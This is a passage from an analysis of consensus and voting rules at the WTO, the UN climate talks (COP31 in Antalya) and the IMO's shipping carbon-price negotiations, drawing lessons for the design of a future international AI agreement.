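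A veto was enough to end the moratorium because it would lapse on a set date unless every member agreed to renew it. The United States and Brazil both wanted an extension but disagreed about its length, so the moratorium was not extended. A temporary AI safeguard that needed consensus for each renewal could lapse in the same way.

The dispute then spread to the reform plan. According to Spisak, the United States refused to endorse the reform text without a deal on the moratorium. Package bargaining thus let a dispute over one issue hold up agreement on another. But the text might have failed anyway, because India opposed a substantive reform work plan. Spisak argues that the quarrel over digital duties was only the trigger, and that the governments had incompatible ideas of what the WTO is for.

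On March 28, India also blocked the investment agreement, this time apparently alone. South Africa and Türkiye had dropped their objections since the previous year. Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade: India blocks IFDA at MC14* that about 130 members supported adding the agreement to Annex 4. Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, and Cameroon, the host, reportedly pleaded with India to let it through.

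Sixty-six members, representing about 70% of world trade, agreed to apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves while they continued to seek its inclusion in Annex 4. They include the EU and China but not the United States. The agreement will enter into force once 45 of them ratify it, and it includes a promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. The moratorium that the full membership lost in Yaoundé could therefore survive in part among this smaller group.

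The conference did adopt some modest decisions, such as one on small economies, and ministers agreed to continue the fisheries talks. The chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said that they had run out of time. Six months later, Cameroon pointed to a cause that changing the voting rule would not fix. In a paper quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), it observed that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decision-making phase.

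### What the Geneva talks have produced since

In May, Türkiye said it would not block a temporary extension of the moratorium, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14*. Even so, the General Council made no concrete decisions when it met on October 5 and 6, and the moratorium was still lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

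The e-commerce agreement has grown to 67 participants but faces a new objection. The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to act as its depositary, the official who receives and records ratifications. In July, India and Pakistan asked what authority the group had to use the WTO's staff and institutions when WTO members had not agreed to the arrangement. The United States and Brazil raised similar doubts, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States repeated its criticism in October, while the EU defended the Director-General, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Evidently, a coalition that works outside a consensus body can still depend on that body's staff and facilities.

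Ratification is also proceeding at an ordinary pace. On October 14, Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement that will run until January 28, 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*).

The reform talks have produced many papers but little agreement. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE: WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) finds that members broadly want to keep consensus but disagree on most of the details. It reports no movement on reforming dispute settlement since December 2024. Small delegations have complained that they cannot keep up with the number of meetings. The WTO (2026) reports that in October members discussed proposals on decision-making from China, India and the United Kingdom.

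WTO members have still made some decisions by consensus, including two that required little of them. In October, they adopted a declaration on trade-related aid, the first in two decades, though Arete News' *WTO adopts first Aid for Trade declaration in two decades* (2026) reports that it came with no new money. On December 4, they adopted 19 recommendations on customs procedures, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026).

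The Director-General told members on November 30 that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area. The chair of the fisheries talks hopes to start negotiating on a text early in 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next Ministerial Conference is due in 2028.

### The argument over consensus

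India's defence of consensus rests partly on package bargaining. In a submission reported by the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, India recalled that the Doha package allowed members to trade concessions across subjects. It argued that adding smaller groups' agreements to Annex 4 would make inclusive results for the whole membership less likely. If rich countries can get the digital rules they want in a separate agreement, they no longer have to offer anything on agriculture in return. India also holds that new negotiations need a mandate from all ministers. After the Yaoundé vetoes, its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that members should settle "guardrails and legal safeguards for plurilaterals" before adding any particular agreement.

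Naidu, of the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, makes a more legal defence. Every government submission she reviewed affirms consensus, but many propose ways to qualify or bypass it, which she calls a contradiction. She notes that members can already conclude a plurilateral agreement outside the WTO without amending anything. On this view, India's veto keeps the investment group's agreement out of WTO law but does not prevent the group's members from cooperating. And if members are willing to reopen the treaty to make plurilateral agreements easier to adopt, developing countries can also ask to reopen the rules they have long wanted to change.

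The EU accepts that a government may object when a key national interest is at stake, and it calls this more restrained use of the veto "responsible consensus". It also wants plurilateral agreements that a single country cannot block, at least where they do not harm countries outside them. The United States goes further. It wants members to be able to form closed groups that keep the benefits for themselves, and it questions the principle that members must treat all their trading partners equally. It suggests that negotiations will otherwise increasingly move elsewhere. Its case is less persuasive because it has spent nearly a decade blocking the appointment of judges.

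The strength of India's objection depends on the kind of agreement. The investment agreement imposes no duties on non-participants, and, as Van den Bossche notes, 90 of the 126 WTO members that first asked to add it were developing countries. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) observes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group opposes plurilaterals, although two thirds of its members have joined this one. The objection is stronger against the closed groups that Washington wants, because these could disadvantage outsiders. A compromise on the investment agreement may be possible. *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (2026) suggests a declaration that it sets no precedent for other plurilaterals and leaves non-participants' rights untouched.

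A voting rule would have changed only some of these outcomes. The investment agreement had the declared support of 129 of the 166 members (78%), so it could have passed even a three-quarters vote. The e-commerce group makes up only 40% of the membership and would have needed many votes from countries that do not want to join. The proposal to appoint judges had the most support, with 157 members (95%) behind it if the EU's member states are counted separately, as Van den Bossche does. But the government that mattered most to its success opposed it.

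## The UN climate talks: consensus because no voting rule was ever adopted

Members of the UN climate talks have never agreed to have a right to vote, while WTO members have one but almost never use it. The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose parties are 197 states and the European Union. The parties meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). COP31 closed in Antalya, Türkiye, on November 22, 2026 without adopting its main political decision.

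### How draft Rule 42 stayed a draft

The treaty required the first COP to adopt rules of procedure, which could include majority voting on particular decisions, but the COP had to adopt those rules by consensus. When members met in Berlin in 1995, they could not agree on draft Rule 42, on how to decide matters of substance. The draft still contains two alternatives. One would allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, and the other would keep consensus for most substantive decisions. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus, and several rich countries did not want to be outvoted on money.

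Members have used the rest of the draft rules ever since without adopting them. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, they again agreed to apply everything except Rule 42, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025). Consensus is the default because members haven't agreed on anything else. Unless they amend the treaty itself, one government can preserve that default by rejecting every alternative.

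The founders of an AI body could make the same mistake by leaving the voting rule to be decided at the first meeting. By then, each state would already have a veto, and those that expected to use it would have little reason to give it up.

### When a chair decides that consensus exists

Because the rules do not define consensus, much depends on the chair, who judges whether an objection is serious enough to prevent a decision.

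At COP15 in Copenhagen in 2009, about two dozen leaders drafted a political deal, the Copenhagen Accord. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last points among themselves. When the text reached the full meeting, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela were among those that objected, partly because a small group had written it. The COP only "took note" of the accord, so it never became a COP decision.

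A year later, in Cancún, countries considered a package with much of the same content, including the aim of keeping global warming below 2°C. Only Bolivia objected, because it thought the package far too weak. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto. She had Bolivia's objection recorded and declared the package adopted. The package set up the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries pay for climate projects.

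The number of objectors was one difference. Another was that Mexico had spent the year consulting widely, which made other delegations more willing to support Espinosa than they had been to defend a text written by a few leaders.

Overruling an objector can cause delays later. In Doha in 2012, the chair pushed through decisions on the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, despite Russia's objection. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine demanded a discussion of how the UNFCCC makes decisions. The resulting dispute over the agenda stopped one of the UNFCCC's two permanent negotiating bodies from doing any work for a two-week session.

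More recent chairs have also moved quickly. In Dubai in 2023, the chair declared the main decision adopted while small island states were still outside the room. Panama, Uruguay and others protested in Belém that the chair had adopted a decision on adaptation (preparing for the effects of climate change) while they were signalling to speak. The chair suspended the meeting for over an hour and said he had not known about their requests, but the decision stood.

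In practice, a small, isolated country has less of a veto than a large one. A chair might use the same discretion to speed up an AI agreement, but not against the United States or China, because the agreement would achieve little unless they complied.

### What consensus has delivered

The climate talks have produced three treaties, and members adopted all of them without a vote.

| Treaty | Talks authorised | Adopted | In force | Total time |
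|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years 11 months |

Ratification accounts for most of the difference in speed between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Negotiators finished Kyoto sooner, but it then took more than seven years to enter into force, compared with less than 11 months for Paris.

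The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets for industrialised countries, but under Paris every country writes its own climate plan and submits a new one every five years. Each plan is meant to be more ambitious than the last. A government can therefore tighten its target without asking the others or ratifying a new treaty.

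This design made consensus much easier because each government decided the content of its own plan, so no country had to accept a target that others had chosen for it. On the last day in Paris, the United States insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" so that rich countries would have no legal duty to set economy-wide emission targets.

The result fits Underdal's law only in part. The binding duties are mostly procedural, as one would expect if the least willing states had to agree. But national plans have become more ambitious. The first draft of the main decision at COP31, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carried out their plans, down from more than 4°C in some projections made before Paris. Cheaper solar and wind power probably explains part of the fall, and some governments may not carry out their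 plans.

### The fossil fuel wording as a test

Burning coal, oil and gas is the main cause of climate change, yet no COP decision called for cutting their use until 2021. The agreements members have reached since then are a more direct test of whether the least willing state sets the outcome.

| Meeting | Wording adopted | Stronger wording that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | "Phasing down" coal power that lacks carbon capture | "Phasing out" that coal power |
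| Dubai, 2023 | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" | A phase-out of fossil fuels |
| Belém, 2025 | No mention of fossil fuels in the main decision | A roadmap for the transition |
| Antalya, 2026 | No main decision | An explicit reference to the transition |

The change in Glasgow came in the final hours, at India's request and with China's support. The adopted text also had no deadline, as Goodfellow (2026) points out in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*, a blog post in favour of voting.

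The Dubai decision is the hardest case for Underdal's law. Saudi Arabia had opposed any wording aimed at fossil fuels but let the decision pass. The host, the United Arab Emirates, was an oil exporter that wanted its meeting to succeed. The text called on countries to contribute in ways they would choose, and it promoted carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, alongside renewable energy. The least willing governments therefore accepted more than they wanted, but the terms obliged them to do very little.

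They did not accept it again in Belém. The Arab Group, which includes Saudi Arabia, said that any text targeting a sector of its members' economies was "off the table". The EU offered to go further on adaptation funding in return for progress on cutting emissions, but the two sides reached no deal on fossil fuels. Brazil, which held the presidency, announced that it would write a roadmap for the transition on its own authority.

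Opponents could refuse to repeat or strengthen the Dubai wording, but it survived this setback because withdrawing it would also have required consensus.

### How the Antalya Pact failed

Türkiye held the presidency of COP31, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. They wanted members to adopt a "cover decision", which became known as the Antalya Pact. A cover decision is a general political text that a presidency can use to settle disputes or raise subjects not on the agenda.

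No rule requires a cover decision. Presidencies usually turn to one late in a meeting, but Tavera and Parra (2026) report in *El fracaso de Antalya* that Türkiye and Australia announced theirs in October and invited every country to suggest its contents. Negotiators used the cover decision for disputes they could not settle elsewhere, and campaigners complained that it took time from the formal agenda.

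The first draft, published on November 16, had 144 paragraphs. According to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026), it mostly collected countries' competing requests without choosing between them. It called for a phase-out of fossil fuels and welcomed Brazil's roadmap. Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026) reported the next day that Russia and the Arab Group had rejected it.

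The final draft had 98 paragraphs and did not mention fossil fuels. Its preamble cited the Dubai decision as a whole, so readers would have had to look up that decision to find its wording on fossil fuels (Goodfellow, 2026, *The COP We Need #7*). The draft was more specific about other subjects. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes a goal for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, and another to expand carbon capture to on the order of billions of tonnes a year.

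The presidency put the text to the closing session on November 22, two days after the meeting was due to end. *Media reaction* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that at least 32 countries rejected it, a count that appears to include each of the EU's 27 member states. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) lists the UK, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands among the non-EU countries that rejected it.

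Their reasons overlapped but differed. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said the bloc would not endorse a decision that did not mention fossil fuels, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). Vanuatu objected to accepting that warming would pass 1.5°C without a credible way to bring it back down. The Marshall Islands opposed the support for carbon capture and said its partners had come "with empty hands". Restoring the fossil fuel wording would therefore not have satisfied every objector.

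### Who was responsible

The governments that formally objected wanted a stronger text, but many participants blame Saudi Arabia. For *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, Volcovici and McFarlane (2026) spoke to negotiators from Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa and small island states, who said that Saudi resistance to wording on fossil fuels was the chief reason for the failure and that Saudi officials had better access to the presidency than others. The Turkish presidency denied favouring anyone. Bowen later said that the EU and others had insisted on keeping the wording, while Saudi Arabia had said "these words must be out".

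OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, blames the EU for the collapse of COP31. Its secretary general said that producers had negotiated in good faith (BNN Bloomberg, *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse*, 2026). He also called the EU hypocritical because its imports of liquefied natural gas nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025 (Li, *欧佩克秘书长指责欧盟阻碍气候谈判*, 2026). COP31's president, the Turkish environment minister Murat Kurum, blamed the failure on the EU's insistence on debating the definition of fossil fuels and on disagreements about money.

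People close to the presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News a more detailed version, reported in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said Türkiye had offered three compromise texts, and that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions before the EU raised objections about trade. This is hard to reconcile with Bowen's account unless the reference was indirect, like the mention of the Dubai decision in the final draft.

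Chatterjee and Kung (2026) also hold the EU responsible in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network. Relying partly on unnamed sources, they say that the EU threatened to walk out and that many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite its faults.

Another dispute concerns money. Jen Iris Allan, who watched the closing session, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that the African Group and many other developing countries blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised. She thinks this explanation got less attention because supporters of the fossil fuel explanation spoke to the media first. Tavera and Parra add that the EU arrived with no new money to offer.

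These accounts mostly disagree about whose demand was unreasonable. Saudi Arabia would not accept an explicit reference to the transition away from fossil fuels, and the EU and its allies would not accept a pact without one. Either side could block the pact. The presidency's final draft left the reference out, so the EU had to object in public and Saudi Arabia did not. If the presidency had restored the reference, Saudi Arabia would probably have had to object instead. A record of formal objections can therefore miss a government that got its way during drafting.

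### Why ambitious countries used a veto

Antalya showed that the countries that want to do least are not the only ones that use vetoes. Bolivia's objection in Cancún had already shown this, but Bolivia was alone and the chair overruled it. No chair could plausibly have overruled the EU, the UK and several of the countries most at risk from rising seas.

In the earlier example of seven states, even the state that wanted the strictest rule accepted a weak one because it was better than none. In Antalya, by contrast, members already had the Dubai decision, and the EU thought the new text would weaken earlier commitments. Some countries also thought parts of the pact, such as its support for carbon capture, were harmful in themselves. Some may also have rejected it to get a better offer next time.

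Voting might not have given these countries what they wanted. If every other state had supported the final draft, it would have received about 84% of the votes, enough to pass under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. The pact would then have become a COP decision despite opposition from the countries that most wanted stronger action.

A vote on Brazil's roadmap would have been much closer. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported including it, which is easily a simple majority but two votes short of two-thirds if all 197 states voted. Chatterjee and Kung also say the groups that did not support it contained more than 100 developing countries. The two figures add up to more than 197, so both can be right only if some countries disagreed with their own groups, which is quite possible. Nobody knows how the countries would have voted, and a presidency that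 expected a vote would have written a different text.

### What COP31 did adopt

It is wrong to say that COP31 ended with no agreement. The presidency says that members agreed on 36 agenda items, including the following:

- **Adaptation Fund:** The fund will move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement and have a new board of 17 members, with a majority from developing countries.
- **Adaptation indicators:** A technical task force will improve the measures of progress that members adopted in Belém.
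- **Climate finance:** A programme of talks will run through 2027 and 2028 and cover rich countries' duty to support poorer ones.
- **Just transition:** Members extended work on helping workers and communities adjust to a cleaner economy by three years. They will develop a new mechanism for this in stages.
- **Carbon markets:** Members adopted further guidance on international trading in emission reductions.
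- **Technology:** Seven decisions included one on which organisation will host the UNFCCC's Climate Technology Centre.

Most of these decisions were modest. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the results on just transition and support after climate disasters as fairly limited or procedural, and Tavera and Parra say nearly all the decisions left the difficult part for 2027. Members did not agree on several other items, including the programme to cut emissions faster and guidance on what national climate plans should contain.

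The pact's collapse did not block the rest of the agenda. Unlike the WTO's reform plan in Yaoundé, the other items did not depend on a deal about something else, so members could adopt them separately.

### Attempts to introduce voting

The most direct proposal is to amend the UNFCCC itself. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico, which had chaired the Cancún meeting, proposed changing Articles 7 and 18 of the treaty so that members could vote as a last resort.

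The amendment could avoid the problem with Rule 42. The parties need consensus to adopt the rules of procedure, but the treaty lets them adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if efforts to reach consensus fail. Three quarters of the parties, about 150, would then have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that did. Saudi Arabia could decline to ratify it and argue that decisions taken by vote did not apply to it. The COP might then have only some parties that accepted voting.

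Nobody has put the proposal to a vote. Goodfellow reported that on COP31's opening day, members held it "in abeyance", leaving it on the list of agenda items without discussing it. Members adopt the agenda by consensus, so opponents can block a vote by preventing discussion of the proposal.

Members did discuss decision-making under a separate item, which grew out of Russia's complaint about Doha. On November 12, Tuvalu asked them to examine what different voting options would mean and suggested a working group. Monaco supported the idea, but the Arab Group opposed it and said consensus was the only way forward. The Environmental Integrity Group, a small negotiating group that includes Mexico and Switzerland, wanted to adopt the draft rules with a voting rule. It also proposed that ministers discuss wider reforms to take effect from COP33 in 2028.

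Panama went furthest. Before the closing session, it demanded a path to simple-majority votes when consensus fails. It also said it would object to any decision that did not reform the rules, which under consensus would amount to a veto.

The first draft of the pact offered three years of high-level consultations on reforming the talks, though it described the process as "consensus based" and did not promise a vote. That offer disappeared with the pact. Members then failed to agree on the decision-making item, so under draft Rule 16 it passed automatically to COP32, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. Members have never formally adopted Rule 16 or Rule 42.

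Even if members eventually adopt a voting rule, they may hesitate to use it, as the postponed carbon price on shipping shows.

### The Santa Marta conference

Some governments have started working on fossil fuels outside the COP. At Belém, Colombia and the Netherlands announced they would host the First International Conference on the Just Transition Away from Fossil Fuels in the Colombian coal port of Santa Marta in April 2026. It was meant for countries that already accepted the need for a transition and wanted to discuss how to carry it out, and they did not need the consent of governments that rejected that aim.

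The results of this wider effort have so far been political and voluntary. Carbon Brief reports that growing coalitions of countries were promoting roadmaps for the transition at COP31. But they could not get Brazil's roadmap into the final draft of the pact, and opponents argued that a formal decision should not include voluntary initiatives. The Santa Marta conference did not create a treaty with binding limits on fossil fuels.

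A coalition can preserve part of a failed agreement. The electrification target was lost when the pact failed, but about 80 countries signed up to it separately. They can pursue it without waiting for COP32, although other countries are not obliged to follow.

Oil exporters can stay out of such coalitions and keep producing, but countries that import fossil fuels can shrink the exporters' market by buying less, without the exporters' permission. The importers' influence depends on how much fuel they buy and whether other customers replace them.

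## Shipping emissions: a body that can vote and has put off deciding

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has the kind of voting rule that the UN climate talks lack. Its members can amend their main pollution treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment can then take effect without governments having to ratify it. In April 2025 they voted to approve a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. On December 4, 2026, they put off adopting it for the second time.

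### How members amend the treaty

The treaty is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, or MARPOL. Its annexes contain the technical rules, and Annex VI covers air pollution. Article 16 governs amendments, and South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces it. In practice, changing an annex takes five steps.

1. **Approval:** The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee, where member states negotiate, approves a draft. A simple majority is enough.
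2. **Waiting period:** The IMO's Secretary-General circulates the draft to governments at least six months before the committee considers adopting it.
3. **Adoption:** Two thirds of the parties present and voting must support the amendment. Only states bound by the annex can vote, and abstentions do not count.
4. **Tacit acceptance:** The committee sets an acceptance date at least ten months away. Objections stop the amendment only if they come from at least a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size.
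5. **Entry into force:** The amendment takes effect six months after the acceptance date for every party that has not opted out.

An amendment can therefore enter into force 16 months after adoption, or 22 months after the Secretary-General circulates it.

A state that rejects an amendment to MARPOL counts as a non-party for that amendment, but MARPOL forbids its parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favourably than other ships. The state's ships may therefore still have to follow the new rule when they visit the ports of states that accepted it. So a government that wants its ships to avoid a rule altogether has good reason to stop other states from adopting it.

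When little is at stake, the procedure takes little more than the minimum time. In April 2016, the committee approved a requirement for large ships to report how much fuel they use. It adopted the rule in October, and the IMO resolution set September 1, 2017 as the acceptance date. The rule entered into force on March 1, 2018, 16 months after adoption. At the October session, the committee also changed a form attached to ships' oil pollution certificates, on the same timetable.

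The IMO introduced tacit acceptance because the older method had stopped working. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The number required also rose as more states joined, so an amendment could need more acceptances than the original treaty had needed. In 1974 members wrote a new treaty that included those amendments and allowed tacit acceptance. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

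### The Net-Zero Framework and the April 2025 vote

Shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023, IMO members set a goal of cutting shipping emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was meant to put that goal into law through Annex VI.

The framework would limit the greenhouse gases released by producing and burning a ship's fuel, per unit of energy the ship uses. Each year would have two limits, one stricter than the other, and both would tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which limits it exceeded. The money would go into a fund that would, among other things, help developing countries move to cleaner shipping.

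BIMCO, a shipowners' association, points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the framework would require fuels that are scarce and probably very expensive, and would collect vast sums of money. Some governments doubted that a pollution treaty could be used to raise money, but the IMO's lawyers advised that it could if the parties so decided.

The committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Supporters included China, India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members, while most opponents were oil producers. The United States had walked out. Excluding abstentions, 80% voted in favour, above the two thirds that adoption would require.

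The support was less solid than that figure suggests. Pacific island states abstained because they thought the framework too weak. They had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions.

### The US threats and the October adjournment

The United States began to threaten the framework's supporters before the April vote and became more specific as adoption approached. In August, the US Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025) called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans and warned other IMO members that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate" if they adopted it. On October 10, four days before the adoption session, the administration published a list of possible penalties. National Law Review's *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"* (2025) summarises them:

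- blocking ships registered in certain countries from US ports
- restricting visas for ships' crews
- charging extra port fees on ships that supporting countries own, operate or register
- imposing penalties connected with US government contracts
- imposing sanctions on officials who sponsor "activist-driven climate policies"

Port fees would seriously threaten countries such as Liberia and Panama, which earn money by registering foreign-owned ships. Owners can move a ship to another country's register fairly easily, so they might leave if keeping the flag meant higher fees at American ports.

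At the session in London, opponents also challenged tacit acceptance. They proposed explicit acceptance instead, under which the framework would take effect only after two thirds of the parties, together representing at least half of world tonnage, had formally accepted it. Article 16 lets the committee choose this method when it adopts an amendment to an annex.

The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance would have mattered a great deal, because under tacit acceptance most governments need to do nothing. Annex VI had 108 parties in 2025. Suppose 50 of them accepted the framework, 20 with small fleets objected and 38 did not reply. The framework would enter into force under tacit acceptance, because stopping it would take 36 objections. It would fail under explicit acceptance, which requires 72 acceptances. Even with 72, it would bind only the states that accepted it.

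The framework also contained fixed dates based on the timetable for tacit acceptance. BIMCO warned that under explicit acceptance, some requirements might have come due before the amendment was in force.

Delegates could not agree which method to use. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that the drafting group left both in the text. The committee came close to voting on the question, but on the last day Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. According to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*, Singapore was the first to suggest the delay.

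The motion to delay needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025), by the engine industry association CIMAC, reports that 21 delegations abstained and eight were absent. China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also supported it earlier, abstained.

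The adjournment also delayed unrelated work. The amendment text contained three uncontroversial changes to Annex VI, including stricter air pollution limits for ships in the Northeast Atlantic. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments. Members adopted the Northeast Atlantic measures about six months later, in the spring of 2026.

### The second deferral

Support for the framework recovered at a meeting in the spring. In *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* (UCL, 2026), shipping researchers at University College London counted 59 states that accepted the original text as the basis for further work. The US State Department described the meeting as its own success. In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, Pigott (2026) said that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without a carbon tax. The two accounts are compatible,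 because members kept the framework under discussion and agreed to consider rival proposals alongside it. In September, Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that the framework had emerged from another round of talks largely intact.

In November, a working group ended without an agreed text, and several delegations again argued that Annex VI could not be used for mandatory payments. Members had provisionally set aside Friday, December 4 to resume the adjourned session and decide, but on the Monday before, they gave the day to the committee's regular meeting instead. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), this ruled out a vote because the Secretary-General had circulated the framework for adoption at the adjourned session, so the regular meeting could only negotiate.

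Members left with an outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) identifies two main ways in which it is weaker than the framework:

- **Limits:** The two limits become one, which would split into two at some later date. The outline gives neither that date nor the level of the limits, so members will have to negotiate both again.
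- **Payments:** A company that missed its target could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind this idea. Because the investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target.

Members are also considering slower cuts in the first years and steeper ones later, with regular reviews of whether enough clean fuel is available. The United States opposes any mandatory charge and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel.

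The new rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), and the first compliance period would begin on January 1, 2030. Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting that October. If members approved a text in April and adopted it in October, it could enter into force in February 2029, after the 16-month minimum.

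| Step | Fuel reporting rule | Framework as first planned | Framework or its replacement now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | April 2016 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Adoption | October 2016 | October 2025 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Entry into force | March 2018 | March 2027 at the earliest | 2029 at the earliest |
| Months from approval to entry into force | 23 | 23 | 45 to 56, if in 2029 |
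| First compliance year | 2019 | 2028 | 2030 |

Ships would begin to comply about 57 months after the April 2025 vote, compared with 33 under the original plan. Tacit acceptance still accounts for only 16 of the 57 months.

### How far US pressure explains the delay

One explanation is that a majority rule cannot help much when a powerful state can punish the majority. The timing supports this, since within a week of the United States publishing its list of penalties, several governments that had approved the framework voted to postpone it or abstained. Voting also makes it easier to target states with threats, because a small state that could have kept quiet under consensus has to publicly take a side.

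UCL's researchers at first treated the changed positions as evidence that the threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. A week later, in UCL's *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* (2025), they still considered American and Saudi pressure central but found it hard to separate the causes of the shift. Governments had other reasons to hesitate, such as the cost of the fuels and the lack of detailed rules on how the fund would spend its money. A vote for delay also does not necessarily mean opposition, since many of the states that had been negative about adoption went back to negotiating the details the following week.

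The voting rule did make obstruction harder. A single objection was not enough, so the framework's opponents had to change the result of the April vote, and they could have done so in three ways:

- 11 supporters could have switched to voting against
- 16 of the states that abstained could have voted against
- 32 supporters could have abstained

A state with a large market and many ways to pressure others can manage the first or second of these, as the October vote suggests, but Bolivia probably could not. Majority voting at the IMO therefore takes the veto away from most countries, while the most powerful keep something close to one if they are willing to put in the effort and lose some goodwill.

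The pressure also had limits. Forty-nine states voted to continue in October despite the threats, and 59 backed the original text as a basis for talks the following spring. But that backing commits a government to much less than a vote to adopt the text, and the United States had aimed its threats at votes for adoption.

An AI agreement could use secret ballots, which would make it harder for one government to punish another for its vote. But secret ballots would also prevent citizens from seeing how their own governments had voted.

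### Whether members chose consensus over a vote

Pressure explains the October adjournment better than it explains December 2026, when members did not vote. They had been seeking consensus for a year. When the IMO (2025) announced the adjournment, it said that members would "continue to work towards consensus" on the framework, although adoption required only a two-thirds majority. When Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez opened the December 2026 meeting, he asked for a measure "agreed by all" and did not mention adoption.

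*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports the reasons Dominguez gave at the close of the meeting for not forcing a decision. He said members were looking for a compromise that could unite countries. If a majority pushed the framework through at the expense of unity, members might struggle to agree on the guidelines, regulations and certification arrangements needed to implement it. He also said that changes of government and unexpected conflicts had altered the political landscape more drastically than he had foreseen.

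His argument has some force, because the framework depends on national authorities to check ships' fuel records and on later decisions about which fuels qualify and how to spend the fund. Governments that lost the vote could obstruct these checks and decisions. Maggi and Morelli's model supports similar caution about majority rule, since outvoted states may not comply. President Trump had already said that the United States would not adhere to the charge, according to The Express Tribune.

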